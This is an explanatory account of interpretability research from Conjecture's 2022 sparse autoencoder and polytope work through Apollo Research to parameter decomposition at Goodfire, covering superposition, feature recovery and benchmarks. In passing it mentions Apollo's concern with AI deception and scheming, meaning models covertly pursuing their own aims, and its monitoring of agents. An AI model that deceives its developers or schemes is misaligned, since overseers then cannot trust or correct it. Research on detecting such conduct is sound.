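# From Conjecture's sparse autoencoders to Apollo Research's parameter decomposition

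## Features, superposition and the people who moved between the groups

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain how a trained neural network turns inputs into outputs by studying the numbers inside it. Much of their work since 2022 starts from one problem, which is that networks seem to represent far more concepts than they have neurons, so individual neurons don't correspond to single concepts. In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the London company Conjecture reported that a simple method could separate these overlapping concepts in artificial data. Sharkey and Braun continued working on the problem at Apollo Research and then at Goodfire, and gave up some of their original assumptions along the way.

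A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix and usually passes the result through a simple non-linear function. The most important one here is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The entries of the matrices are the network's weights, or parameters, which are fixed after training. The lists of numbers that pass between layers are activations, and they differ from input to input. An activation with 512 entries is a point in 512-dimensional space. Where a layer applies its non-linear function to each entry separately, researchers call each entry a neuron.

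A neural network would be easiest to understand if each neuron responded to only one thing. Some neurons in image classifiers nearly do this, responding to curves, for example, and little else. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, reports that such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. Many neurons are instead polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. If a neuron fires for both legal citations and Korean text, its firing alone does not show which of the two the network has detected.

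These "things" are called features, a term that is hard to define. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and wrote with one in mind, without wanting to commit to it. Under that definition, a feature is a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would give its own neuron. They were more definite that networks store features as directions. If feature 1 has direction W₁ and strength x₁, and feature 2 has direction W₂ and strength x₂, the activation is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂. The best-known evidence comes from word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near "queen", as it should if gender and royalty each have a direction.

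### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition is the storing of more features than a layer has dimensions. Suppose a layer has two dimensions and the network has three features to keep track of. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, but three arrows fit evenly around a circle, 120 degrees apart:

W₁ = (1, 0), W₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), W₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of the activation with a feature's arrow gives a reading of how strongly that feature is present. Each arrow has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with each of the others. The −0.5 is interference, which means that the presence of one feature disturbs the readings for the other two. A ReLU can remove some of this interference.

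| Features present | Activation | Readings for 1, 2, 3 | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature present, the reading is perfect. With two, both come out at half strength, and with three, the arrows cancel and none can be read. The arrangement's usefulness therefore depends on how often features occur together. If each of the three is present on half of all inputs, independently of the others, then 57% of the inputs that contain any feature contain more than one. If each is present on one input in twenty, the figure is 5%. Features that are rarely present are called sparse, and sparse features can share space with little interference.

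The example also shows where polysemantic neurons could come from. The first entry of the activation rises with feature 1 and falls with the other two; the second rises with feature 2 and falls with feature 3. Neither entry represents a single feature, although each feature has a definite direction. Larger spaces can hold far more features than the plane, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

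### Anthropic's toy model

That such an arrangement is possible does not mean that training will find it. Elhage and colleagues tested this in September 2022 with a network small enough to inspect completely. Its input x is a list of n numbers, each standing for one feature. Each number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise falls at random between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze x into a shorter list h of m numbers and then rebuild it:

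h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The columns of W are the features' directions, like the three arrows above. Multiplying by Wᵀ gives the dot-product readings, and b is a list of adjustable offsets. Training minimises the squared error between x and x′, with each feature's error weighted by its importance Iᵢ.

In one experiment the network had 20 features and 5 dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. A version without the ReLU always stored the five most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. The ReLU version did the same when features were dense. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them, first in pairs that pointed in opposite directions and then in more crowded arrangements. With five equally important, sparse features in two dimensions, the directions formed a pentagon.

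The explanation lies in how the loss breaks up. Elhage and colleagues grouped its terms by the number of features present:

L = (1−S)ⁿLₙ + … + (1−S)Sⁿ⁻¹L₁ + SⁿL₀

Here Lₖ is the contribution from inputs with exactly k features present. When S is close to 1, L₁ and L₀ dominate, so performance depends mainly on how well the network handles one feature at a time. In that case the ReLU sets negative interference to zero, as in the first row of the table, and a slightly negative offset b can remove small positive interference as well. A purely linear network can't filter out interference this way, so the harm from interference always outweighs the benefit of an extra feature.

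The same paper measures what fraction of a dimension each feature gets. It divides the squared length of the feature's direction by the sum of that direction's squared overlaps with every direction, including itself. In the triangle, each feature gets 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼), or two thirds of a dimension. As sparsity changed, trained networks tended to jump between such fractions, and they switched abruptly from leaving a feature out to storing it in superposition.

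Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features, a task that takes two neurons per feature if features don't share neurons. When the features were sparse enough, the networks handled more features than they had neurons. So networks can compute in superposition as well as store features in it, which becomes important when researchers turn from activations to weights.

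This proves that superposition happens in a network whose features the experimenters specified by hand. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to occur in real networks too, but were much less sure that the neat geometry would. Their evidence for real networks was indirect, in that superposition would explain the polysemantic neurons researchers had already observed.

Elhage and colleagues cared about superposition because of safety. Someone who could list every feature in a network could start to make claims about what the network will never do, and superposition makes such a list hard to produce. One remedy is to train networks without superposition, but this would probably reduce performance a good deal. Another is to leave an ordinary network unchanged and work out its feature directions after training, which they recognised as a fairly standard problem with an existing literature.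 They also considered combining the two.

### Sparse dictionary learning before 2022

That literature is about sparse dictionary learning, or sparse coding. It starts from a large collection of vectors and looks for a set of directions, the dictionary, such that each vector is approximately a weighted sum of only a few of them. The dictionary may contain more directions than the space has dimensions. Older tools such as principal component analysis cannot do this, since they find at most one direction per dimension. A typical version minimises

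‖a − Σ cᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ |cᵢ|

where a is the vector, the dᵢ are the dictionary's directions and the cᵢ are the weights for this particular vector. The first term rewards accurate rebuilding. The second, the L1 penalty, pushes most of the weights to zero, and λ sets the balance. Counting the non-zero weights would be the more obvious penalty, but a count gives gradient-based training nothing to follow.

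Without such a penalty, the problem has no single answer. The three arrows above add up to zero, so the activation (1, 0) equals W₁, but it also equals 2W₁ + W₂ + W₃ and infinitely many other combinations. The L1 penalty selects W₁ alone. When two features are present, the answer also depends on whether weights can be negative. If they cannot, the best description of (0.5, 0.87) is W₁ + W₂, which restores both features to full strength where the simple readings gave half. If they can, −W₃ has a smaller penalty, but it is wrong. Recovery therefore depends on correct assumptions about the features as well as on the algorithm. When all three features are present, the activation is zero, so no method can recover them.

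In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field applied sparse coding to small patches of natural photographs. The dictionary they obtained consisted largely of short, oriented edges, much like the patterns that cells in the visual cortex respond to. Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022) cites their paper among its precedents, along with work by Chen and colleagues in 2001 and Donoho and colleagues in 2003.

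Sanjeev Arora and colleagues applied the idea to language. They suggested that the vector for a word with several meanings is a superposition of the vectors for each meaning, and that word vectors in general are sparse sums of a limited set of "atoms of discourse". Elhage and colleagues say they know of no earlier reference to superposition in artificial networks. Gabriel Goh then extended the idea to other kinds of vectors.

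In 2021 Zeyu Yun and colleagues trained dictionaries on the activations of a transformer. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) cites their work for using several layers at once, and lists the Conjecture report among those that use one layer at a time.

Conjecture thus took the diagnosis and the family of methods from earlier work. It added a test of whether a sparse autoencoder, a network with one hidden layer that reconstructs activations from a few active units, recovers feature directions that the experimenters had planted.

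### From Conjecture to Apollo Research to Goodfire

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture as a for-profit company backed by venture capital. The company announced its launch on 8 April 2022 (Conjecture, 2022). Its early staff came mostly from EleutherAI, an open research collective, and its agenda already included interpretability methods that could scale to models with billions of parameters. Sharkey was a research engineer at Conjecture. Black ran the company with the other founders and also commented on the sparse autoencoder report.

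Apollo Research followed in London on 29 May 2023. Its main worry was deception, where AI systems appear to share their developers' aims but do not. Apollo Research (2023) planned to test for this by examining models' behaviour and, through interpretability, their internals. It was also working on superposition, among other problems. Apollo Research's longer launch post lists Marius Hobbhahn as director, Sharkey as research and strategy lead, Braun as lead engineer and Lucius Bushnaq, who has a doctorate in physics, as a research scientist. It also lists Millidge, who soon left for another opportunity.

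That summer Bushnaq and Braun were leading the interpretability work with guidance from Sharkey, as Apollo Research told prospective applicants. The team grew, and Stefan Heimersheim, Jake Mendel and Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill co-wrote Apollo's one-year update, published in May 2024, according to the AI Alignment Forum's *Apollo Research (org)* page.

By the end of 2024 the team had doubts about sparse dictionary learning and was developing a way to decompose a network's weights instead. In its *18-month update* (2024), Apollo Research also said that the field needed an organisation outside the leading AI companies to improve and attack interpretability methods, and that it wanted to be that organisation.

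Mendel joined the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in November, according to its page on him, though *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025), the first paper on parameter decomposition, still lists him as an Apollo author. In June 2025 the podcast host Daniel Filan introduced Sharkey as a researcher at Goodfire, an interpretability company, who had "recently left" Apollo (*Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*). *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) lists all three at Goodfire, with a footnote that Bushnaq and Braun did most of their work on it while still at Apollo. Heimersheim went to the research organisation FAR.AI and, after February 2026, to Google DeepMind, according to his FAR.AI profile.

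Apollo itself moved on to other work. The last interpretability post on LessWrong's *Apollo Research (org)* page dates from April 2025. In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, with a product team to monitor AI agents. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes work on scheming (AI systems covertly pursuing aims of their own), monitoring and governance, and mentions no interpretability team. The interpretability work probably ended at Apollo because the people doing it had left. Sharkey, Braun and Bushnaq continued it at Goodfire, where they applied parameter decomposition to a language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*.

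### The assumptions

The 2022 work on sparse autoencoders took several things for granted, and its authors and their later colleagues came to test them in roughly this order:

- Features are directions in activation space.
- A network has a true, finite set of features, and a method can recover it.
- The recovered directions are meaningful in real models.
- A dictionary that rebuilds activations well has found what matters to the network.
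- Activations are the right thing to decompose.

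## Are features directions? Conjecture's doubts in 2022

Conjecture's sparse autoencoder report of December 2022 assumed that features are directions. Three months earlier, all three of its authors had co-written *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022), which argues that directions are not enough. The paper, which Conjecture posted on 23 September, proposes describing a network by the regions into which its neurons divide activation space.

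### How ReLUs divide activation space

A ReLU neuron is off when its weighted inputs and offset add up to less than zero, so its input space has a flat boundary, with the neuron on at one side and off at the other. Take a layer with two inputs, x and y, and two neurons:

A = ReLU(x − 1), B = ReLU(y − 1)

The two boundaries cut the plane into four regions.

| Region | A, B on? | Output |
|---|---|---|
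| x below 1, y below 1 | 0, 0 | (0, 0) |
| x above 1, y below 1 | 1, 0 | (x − 1, 0) |
| x below 1, y above 1 | 0, 1 | (0, y − 1) |
| x above 1, y above 1 | 1, 1 | (x − 1, y − 1) |

Within each region, the layer applies the same affine map to every input, meaning it multiplies by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed offset. The layer computes D(Wa + b), where a is the input, W and b are the layer's weights and biases, and D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. D changes only at a boundary between regions. A chain of affine maps is also affine, so a deep ReLU network applies a single affine map to all inputs that turn the same neurons on and off.

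These flat-sided regions are polytopes, the many-dimensional versions of polygons. N neurons can create up to 2ᴺ of them. Real networks have fewer, but still far too many to list, so Black and colleagues identified each region by its "spline code", the string of ones and zeros in the middle column. Two regions that share a boundary differ in one neuron's digit. Unless that neuron has unusually large weights, the network does nearly the same thing on both sides of the boundary.

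The idea that features are directions runs into trouble when an activation changes length. In the example, the inputs (0.8, 0.4), (1.6, 0.8) and (4, 2) all point the same way, so if features are directions, they express the same feature at different strengths. Yet the layer's outputs are (0, 0), (0.6, 0) and (3, 1). The first is zero, and the other two point in different directions. A linear network could not do this, because doubling its input would double its output.

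Black and colleagues showed the effect in InceptionV1, an image classifier that interpretability researchers had already studied closely. When they scaled up the hidden activations for a picture of a cougar without changing their direction, the network's classification changed to "cheetah". They concluded that a direction represents a feature only within some range of lengths, and that treating features as directions gives no way to work out that range. The range matters for safety because a model may behave unpredictably outside it.

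Conjecture's researchers did not want to abandon directions altogether. Some concepts are related, as "cheetah" is to "big cat", and other researchers had used directions to reconstruct parts of InceptionV1 by hand. Conjecture proposed treating a feature as a group of neighbouring regions in which the network behaves similarly. Within a single region, this is consistent with the view that features are directions.

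### The experiments

If the proposal is right, small regions of activation space should each have one meaning, even where a direction has several. To check this, Black and colleagues used a standard clustering algorithm to group nearby activations in the image classifier InceptionV1 and the language model GPT-2 small. For GPT-2, they sampled six tokens (words or pieces of words) from each 1,024-token passage and clustered the full vectors of 3,072 neuron activations, as Sharkey explained in a comment on the post. Most clusters had one recognisable theme, such as a kind of animal in InceptionV1 or DNA strings in GPT-2.

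Clustering the spline codes also worked, although a code records only which neurons are on. One cluster from an early layer contained "http" and "https", and one from a later layer contained terms for groups of patients in medical trials. The researchers named the clusters by reading examples, and one label in the appendix has a question mark.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because inputs with similar meanings should also have similar activations if features are directions. Clusters of whole activation vectors also can't show whether different meanings occupy separate stretches of a single polysemantic direction. One commenter suggested a harder test that could show this, which is to measure how far each activation extends along such a direction.

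The paper's closest experiment to such a test supports the view that features are directions. Black and colleagues extracted 64 directions from layer 4 of GPT-2 small with non-negative matrix factorisation, an older method that describes data as sums of parts, and checked which clusters lay closest to each direction. Most of the directions had a single meaning, whereas they might have found a mixture of themes if a direction's meaning depended on the region. Black and colleagues accept that both models use directions to some extent.

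In a second experiment, Black and colleagues tested whether boundaries are denser between activations of different classes than between activations of the same class. They counted the neurons whose state differed between two activations, then divided by the distance between the activations, because activations of different classes also lie further apart. In trained InceptionV1, the density was lower for pairs from the same class. The difference was small but far beyond chance, and it was larger in layers nearer the output. An untrained copy of the network did not show it.

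The third experiment scaled activations again. If boundaries limit the range in which a direction keeps its meaning, the classifier's answer should change where an activation crosses many of them. Shrinking an activation moved it through a dense shell of boundaries about halfway to the origin. Stretching it moved it into areas with fewer and fewer boundaries, but the answer still changed there. Black and colleagues concluded that boundaries mark at most the inner edge of the range. They therefore don't explain the cougar example, where the answer changed as the activation grew.

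### Objections and replies

Several readers questioned the argument in comments on the post. One said the scaling result was unsurprising, since the later layers hadn't learned to handle scaled-up activations. Sharkey agreed, and said the experiment was meant only to challenge versions of the features-as-directions view that set no limits on length.

Another objection concerned layer normalisation, a step in transformers, the networks behind modern language models. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, so an activation and its double come out identical. The commenter argued that if meaning depended on regions, this rescaling would keep moving activations into the wrong ones, so training should favour meaningful directions.

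Sharkey found this reasonable, but replied that a network can have both meaningful directions and meaningful regions. If all boundaries pass through the origin, each region extends outwards indefinitely, and the regions are in effect directions. The two-neuron example is such a case without its offsets. Its neurons become ReLU(x) and ReLU(y), its regions are the four quadrants, and every positive multiple of (2, 1) stays in the same quadrant. Sharkey added that each layer is still non-linear and that Conjecture had not thought much about normalisation.

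The objection largely defeats the scaling argument for GPT-2. The model normalises activations immediately before each MLP layer (the part of a transformer block that contains its neurons), so an activation's length has essentially no influence on which neurons in that layer turn on. The objection does not defeat the argument from superposition, because adding a second feature changes an activation's direction as well as its length, and this can still move it across a boundary.

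The same commenter noted that every ReLU network divides space into regions, even one with random weights, so the existence of regions isn't evidence of what a network has learned. The untrained copy of InceptionV1 partly answers this objection, because it lacked both the class difference and the shell. But it was an imperfect control, because its activations converged on the same output whatever the input, possibly due to a quirk in that version of the network.

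*On polytopes*, a later critique, goes further and treats individual regions as mostly noise. If you draw a sine wave with straight segments whose endpoints fall at random, you can learn almost nothing about the wave from the length of any one segment, but a good drawing needs more segments where the curve bends sharply. On this account, the density of boundaries between regions roughly measures how curved the network's function is. This fits Conjecture's results well, since the trained and untrained networks differed in boundary density.

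The most damaging objection came from a reader who asked how regions could help separate the "sunny day" in a photograph from the duck, so that someone could recombine the two. If features are directions, one can recombine them by adding vectors. Sharkey called this problem one of the major open questions, and conceded that clustering does not decompose anything, because a region with one overall meaning may still combine several features. He suggested looking for directions among the spline codes, but expected them to interact too much for simple addition to work.

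Black and colleagues had themselves recognised that a set of clusters is a dictionary in which only one entry can be active at a time, and they wanted several entries to be active at once. They considered a sparse dictionary "a crucial step toward understanding", but not a complete answer, because each combination of active features interferes in its own way and so turns on different neurons. They accepted that a researcher might predict the network's behaviour without regions if interference is always negligible on the inputs that occur in practice.

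Conjecture soon turned to other work. *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research* (Conjecture, 2022), published on 16 November, still listed non-linear representations as a likely obstacle even after superposition is solved. It warned that researchers who look only at linear representations might wrongly judge a capable model safe. A week later, in a review of its first eight months co-written by Black, joint first author of the polytope paper, Conjecture (2022) called the practical usefulness of polytopes "negligible" and saw no clear way to interpret networks with them. The doubts about directions were unresolved when the sparse autoencoder report appeared, but directions could at least be added and decomposed.

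### Reading the weights directly

Beren Millidge and Sid Black also tried a different approach at Conjecture in 2022. Instead of collecting activations, they looked for meaningful directions in the weights of GPT-2, using singular value decomposition. This standard technique writes any matrix M as a sum of simple pieces:

M = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how far the input extends along a direction vᵢ, multiplies that by a number sᵢ, and outputs that amount of another direction uᵢ. The v's are at right angles to one another, and so are the u's. The pieces are ordered from the largest sᵢ to the smallest, so the first few show where the matrix has its largest effects.

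A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, and every block adds to it. Attention heads move information between tokens, and MLP layers process each token separately. Millidge and Black decomposed the matrix that determines what an attention head copies from one token to another, and the input and output matrices of each MLP layer.

To interpret a singular vector, they multiplied it by the matrix that GPT-2 uses to turn the final residual stream into scores for the next token. They then looked for a theme among the highest-scoring tokens. In GPT-2 medium, one head in block 22 had separate vectors for writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. Another head had a vector with words for fire at one end and words for ice at the other. Random matrices produced no such themes.

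The largest singular vector was usually an exception, corresponding only to very common words. Davis Brown, who had worked with colleagues on the same idea in image classifiers, also found the top direction harder to interpret. In one classifier, it often responded to fur or hair, which many classes share.

To measure how common the themes were, Millidge and Black labelled 960 vectors by hand, 40 from the input matrix of each of the 24 MLP layers. They counted a vector as interpretable if roughly 70 to 80% of its top tokens fitted one theme. Few vectors were interpretable in the earliest blocks, but most were in the later ones.

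They then had GPT-3 propose a theme for each vector and check it with a second prompt. Across three sizes of GPT-2, the share of interpretable vectors often rose from 40–50% in early blocks to 80–90% in late ones. In the hand count, the largest and smallest of the 40 vectors were the least interpretable, but GPT-3 found little difference between large and small ones. Millidge and Black thought GPT-3 was biased towards finding themes, so the hand count is probably more reliable.

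A theme among tokens does not prove that the network uses the direction, so Millidge and Black tested whether it does by subtracting a single piece sᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ from the matrix. Without the "fire" piece, GPT-2 gave a much lower probability to the word "fire" after a prompt where that word was expected. Removing other pieces from the same head had less effect, and removing the "ice" piece made "fire" more likely. But deleting one piece rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, because many blocks contribute to the same result.

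Millidge and Black took their results as fairly strong support for the idea that features are directions, at least in networks with a residual stream, even though both had co-written the polytope paper. Their evidence is narrower than that conclusion, because projecting onto the vocabulary let them recognise only features that resemble sets of words. This may be why the early blocks looked so poor.

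Their method needs no data because the weights are already known, but the weights alone are not enough to tell what the network does with a particular input. Apollo's later work would decompose the parameters but use inputs to find the pieces, as Sharkey told Filan in 2025. Other researchers have since returned to singular vectors. *Beyond Components* uses them to separate computations within a single head or MLP layer, and *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* offers them as an alternative to training sparse autoencoders.

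Singular value decomposition cannot recover all the features in superposition, however well its directions are labelled. Like principal component analysis, it finds at most one direction per dimension, so it could never recover all three arrows in a plane. In GPT-2 medium, it finds at most 64 directions per attention head. A commenter therefore suggested sparse coding. In December, Sharkey considered using singular vectors as the starting point for training a sparse autoencoder.

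## Can the true features be recovered? Conjecture's 2022 sparse autoencoder report

Even if features are directions, a researcher who has only a network's activations still has to find those directions. A dictionary can reconstruct the activations well and still contain the wrong directions. Conjecture tested a sparse autoencoder on data made from known directions, and it found them. This slightly surprised the researchers, who had thought it quite possible that the autoencoder would learn directions that kept its loss low but had little to do with how they had made the data. Conjecture published the results as an interim report so that other groups could start using the method early.

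### Artificial activations with known features

Conjecture drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space, each of length 1, to serve as the ground truth features. Each artificial activation x is a sum of a few of them:

x = Σ bᵢsᵢFᵢ

Here Fᵢ is the direction of feature i. The number bᵢ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent, and sᵢ is its strength, a random number between 0 and 1. On average, five of the 512 features are present.

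Real features presumably differ in frequency and tend to occur together, so Conjecture tried to build in both properties. To set each feature's probability of being present, it drew 512 numbers, one per feature, from a normal distribution with random correlations and converted each to a value between 0 and 1 according to where it fell in the distribution. It then multiplied these values by a factor that shrinks exponentially from the first feature to the last, and rescaled them so that five features would be present on average.

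One reader objected that this procedure correlates the features' probabilities but not the features, so once the probabilities are set, knowing that feature 1 is present gives no information about feature 2. Sharkey agreed. The features may therefore have been easier to recover than Conjecture intended.

The features also barely interfered with one another. Two random directions in 256 dimensions typically have a dot product of about ±0.06. With four other features present, the dot-product reading for a fifth feature is typically off by about 0.07, which is small compared with the average strength of 0.5. In the triangle of three arrows, a single other feature at full strength shifted the reading by 0.5. Readers suspected that interference is much stronger in real networks, and Sharkey thought this probably explained much of the later trouble with the language model.

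### The autoencoder and its loss

The autoencoder has two steps:

c = ReLU(Wx + b)

x′ = Dc

The encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix W, adds the offsets b and applies a ReLU, which gives one non-negative number for each latent. The decoder then multiplies each latent's direction, a column of D, by that latent's number and adds up the results. Older sparse coding methods usually search for the best numbers separately for each vector, whereas this encoder has to find them with a single matrix multiplication.

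Conjecture trained the autoencoder to minimise

L = (1/h) ‖x − x′‖² + (α/J) Σ cⱼ

where h is the number of entries in the activation and J is the number of latents. This is the usual sparse coding loss, with α in the role of λ. Conjecture kept every column of D at length 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could shrink all the amounts cⱼ, lengthen the columns to compensate and so avoid the penalty without becoming any sparser.

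This loss does not contain the true directions Fᵢ. If the columns of D end up matching them, it is because describing the data with the true directions gives the lowest loss.

### Scoring the match

An autoencoder can learn the right directions in any order, so comparing the first column of D with the first feature would be pointless. Conjecture instead looked for each feature's best match among the latents and averaged the results. Its score, the mean max cosine similarity (MMCS), is

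MMCS = (1/G) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(Fᵢ, Dⱼ)

where G is the number of true features. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

Suppose the true features are the three arrows W₁, W₂ and W₃ in the plane, and an autoencoder has learned three latents that point right, up and down.

| True feature | Right (1, 0) | Up (0, 1) | Down (0, −1) | Best match |
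|---|---|---|---|---|
| W₁ = (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| W₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.87 |
| W₃ = (−0.5, −0.87) | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The MMCS is (1 + 0.87 + 0.87)/3, or 0.91, although two of the three latents are wrong by 30 degrees. With only two dimensions, even a wrong latent is close to some true feature. In 256 dimensions, 512 random latents would score only about 0.2, so a score close to 1 is much stronger evidence that the latents match the true features.

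The score also misses some errors. Adding a fourth latent to the example could never lower it, however wrong that latent was, and one latent can be the best match for several features. An average of 0.5 could mean the autoencoder has found half the features perfectly or all of them badly. Conjecture itself pointed out that MMCS doesn't detect redundant copies of a feature. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) prevents features from sharing a latent by pairing each latent with at most one feature and choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity.

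### What the autoencoder recovered

With 512 latents, the autoencoder recovered nearly all the features for any penalty strength α between about 0.03 and 0.3. Too few latents were active when the penalty was stronger, and too many when it was weaker. With a weaker penalty, the autoencoder could rebuild the activations accurately even though its directions were wrong, so reconstruction error alone can't show whether an autoencoder has found the true features.

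Extra latents did little harm. Dictionaries with one to eight times as many latents as there were true features recovered almost all of those features, and the MMCS fell only slowly as the dictionaries grew. This was encouraging because nobody knows how many features a real network has, and it suggested that a researcher could choose a large dictionary without knowing the number.

Larger dictionaries needed a larger α. A reader noticed how regular this relationship was and correctly guessed that Conjecture had divided the penalty by the number of latents, which is the 1/J in the loss. In a dictionary eight times as large, each unit of latent activity is penalized an eighth as much, so α has to be eight times as large to compensate. Much of the relationship between dictionary size and α was therefore probably a product of this choice rather than a fact about features. Sharkey first defended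 the division as practical, but later called it "pretty silly" and credited Logan Smith, who worked on the follow-up, with spotting the problem.

Conjecture also tried denoising autoencoders, which learn to rebuild an activation from a copy with random noise added. These recovered the features too, but usually slightly less well and only within a narrower range of noise levels, so Conjecture stayed with the L1 penalty.

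Getting the sparsity right still matters in autoencoders that no longer use this penalty. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found that an autoencoder mixes correlated features together if its L0, the average number of latents active on one input, is too low. They criticised the common practice of treating L0 as a free choice that affects only reconstruction.

### Harder artificial data

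A test with only twice as many features as dimensions is mild. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 present at a time, and scored each feature by its best match, as Conjecture had. Interference is much stronger in this setup, and the reading for one feature is typically off by almost half the feature's own strength.

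They tried four newer types of autoencoder, none of which uses Conjecture's L1 penalty. One, TopK, keeps only a fixed number of the most active latents on each input and sets the rest to zero. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three types recovered almost none. One of those three matched only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8, although its reconstructions explained about two thirds of the variance in the data.

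With unequal frequencies, which are more realistic, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%. All four mainly found the most common features. Conjecture's data also had unequal frequencies, but Conjecture later suspected that it had made the frequencies too similar.

No type of autoencoder perfectly recovered the features in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, even though those features are directions by construction. This makes it harder to blame poor results in real networks on the assumption that features are directions. The benchmark has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with correlations and with hierarchies in which a feature such as "dog" can be present only if "animal" is. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also measured how well each latent detects its matching feature, using a score on which 1 is perfect. The best type of autoencoder reached about 0.88, while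 simple classifiers given the correct answers reached 0.97.

The benchmark deliberately handicaps the autoencoders by giving them only 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that this is normal for language models, where the true features probably outnumber the latents. Conjecture's best results, by contrast, came from dictionaries at least as large as the true set.

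Together, these experiments narrow the 2022 result considerably. A sparse autoencoder can recover features that are fixed directions, but whether it does depends on how crowded they are, how unequal their frequencies are and how the autoencoder enforces sparsity. In a real network, nobody can look up whether the features are fixed directions, how crowded they are or how often each one occurs.

### Choosing the settings without the answers

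Conjecture knew that it could not compute the MMCS with the ground truth for a real model. It therefore looked for signs of good settings that it could observe without the ground truth, and checked them on the artificial data first. It wanted several signs because any one might fail if real activations differed from artificial ones.

The simplest sign was dead latents, which Conjecture called dead neurons: latents that have stopped responding to any input. A latent that never becomes active gets no training signal, so it stays dead. Conjecture counted a latent as dead if it had been inactive for the last 500 batches of artificial data. Dead latents almost never appeared while the dictionary had no more latents than there were features. They began to appear when the dictionary or the penalty became too large. The largest dictionary with no dead latents had exactly as many latents as there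 were features. The highest penalty that produced no dead latents at that size was an α of 0.177, well inside the range that worked.

The next sign was a flat region in the loss, which Conjecture called loss stickiness. As α rose, the reconstruction error stayed roughly constant for a while and then jumped. The L1 part of the loss also had a flat stretch before it fell to zero, at which point no latents were active. The MMCS was high where the two flat stretches overlapped. This makes sense if the autoencoder has found the true features, because there is then no sparser way to describe the data, and accuracy drops only when the penalty is large enough. If the dictionary was too small, there was no such region, since any extra sparsity made the reconstruction worse.

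Conjecture combined the two parts of the loss into one number by taking the logarithm of each, putting them on the same scale and adding them. A reader called the resulting plot "cursed", and Sharkey agreed that looking at each part separately would be better.

The most ambitious test compared dictionaries with each other. It assumes that two dictionaries must agree if both have found the true features, and will probably differ if both are wrong. Conjecture measured agreement by computing the MMCS with the smaller dictionary in place of the true features, and predicted the result in four cases.

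| Smaller dictionary | Larger dictionary | Expected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Right size | Right size (different random start) | Highest, because both contain all the true features |
| Too small | Right size | Lower, because the smaller one contains mixtures of features or only the common ones |
| Right size | Too large | Highest, because the score ignores the larger one's spare latents |
| Too large | Even larger | Fairly high, but the smaller one's dead latents have no good match |

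Agreement should therefore peak when the smaller dictionary's size and the penalty are both right. Conjecture reported such a peak in the artificial data. But one reader pointed out that agreement was very high over a range of sizes and seemed to be highest at half the true number of features. The reader attributed this to a small dictionary learning only the most common true features, which all have good matches in a larger one. Korznikov and colleagues' finding that autoencoders favour common features supports this explanation. If it is right, the test can suggest that a dictionary's directions are correct, but it can't show that the dictionary is complete.

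### Is there only one way to be right?

The premise has some mathematical support. Conjecture cited a textbook proof that L1 minimisation can recover sparse combinations of features. Hillar and Sommer's *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) matches the premise more closely. It considers vectors built from m unknown directions, with at most k of them active in each vector, and assumes that no two different combinations of at most k directions produce the same vector.

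Under these conditions, and with enough suitably varied vectors, the original dictionary is the only set of m directions that can rebuild every vector exactly using at most k directions for each. Only the order and scale of its directions can differ.

The reason is easy to see when k is 1, because each vector then lies on one of m lines through the origin. Another dictionary with m directions has to cover all m lines, and each direction can cover only one, so the dictionary must contain one direction along each line. The proof for larger k is harder and uses the planes and higher-dimensional spaces that groups of k directions span.

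The three arrows meet these conditions only while one feature is present at a time, since W₁ + W₂ equals −W₃.

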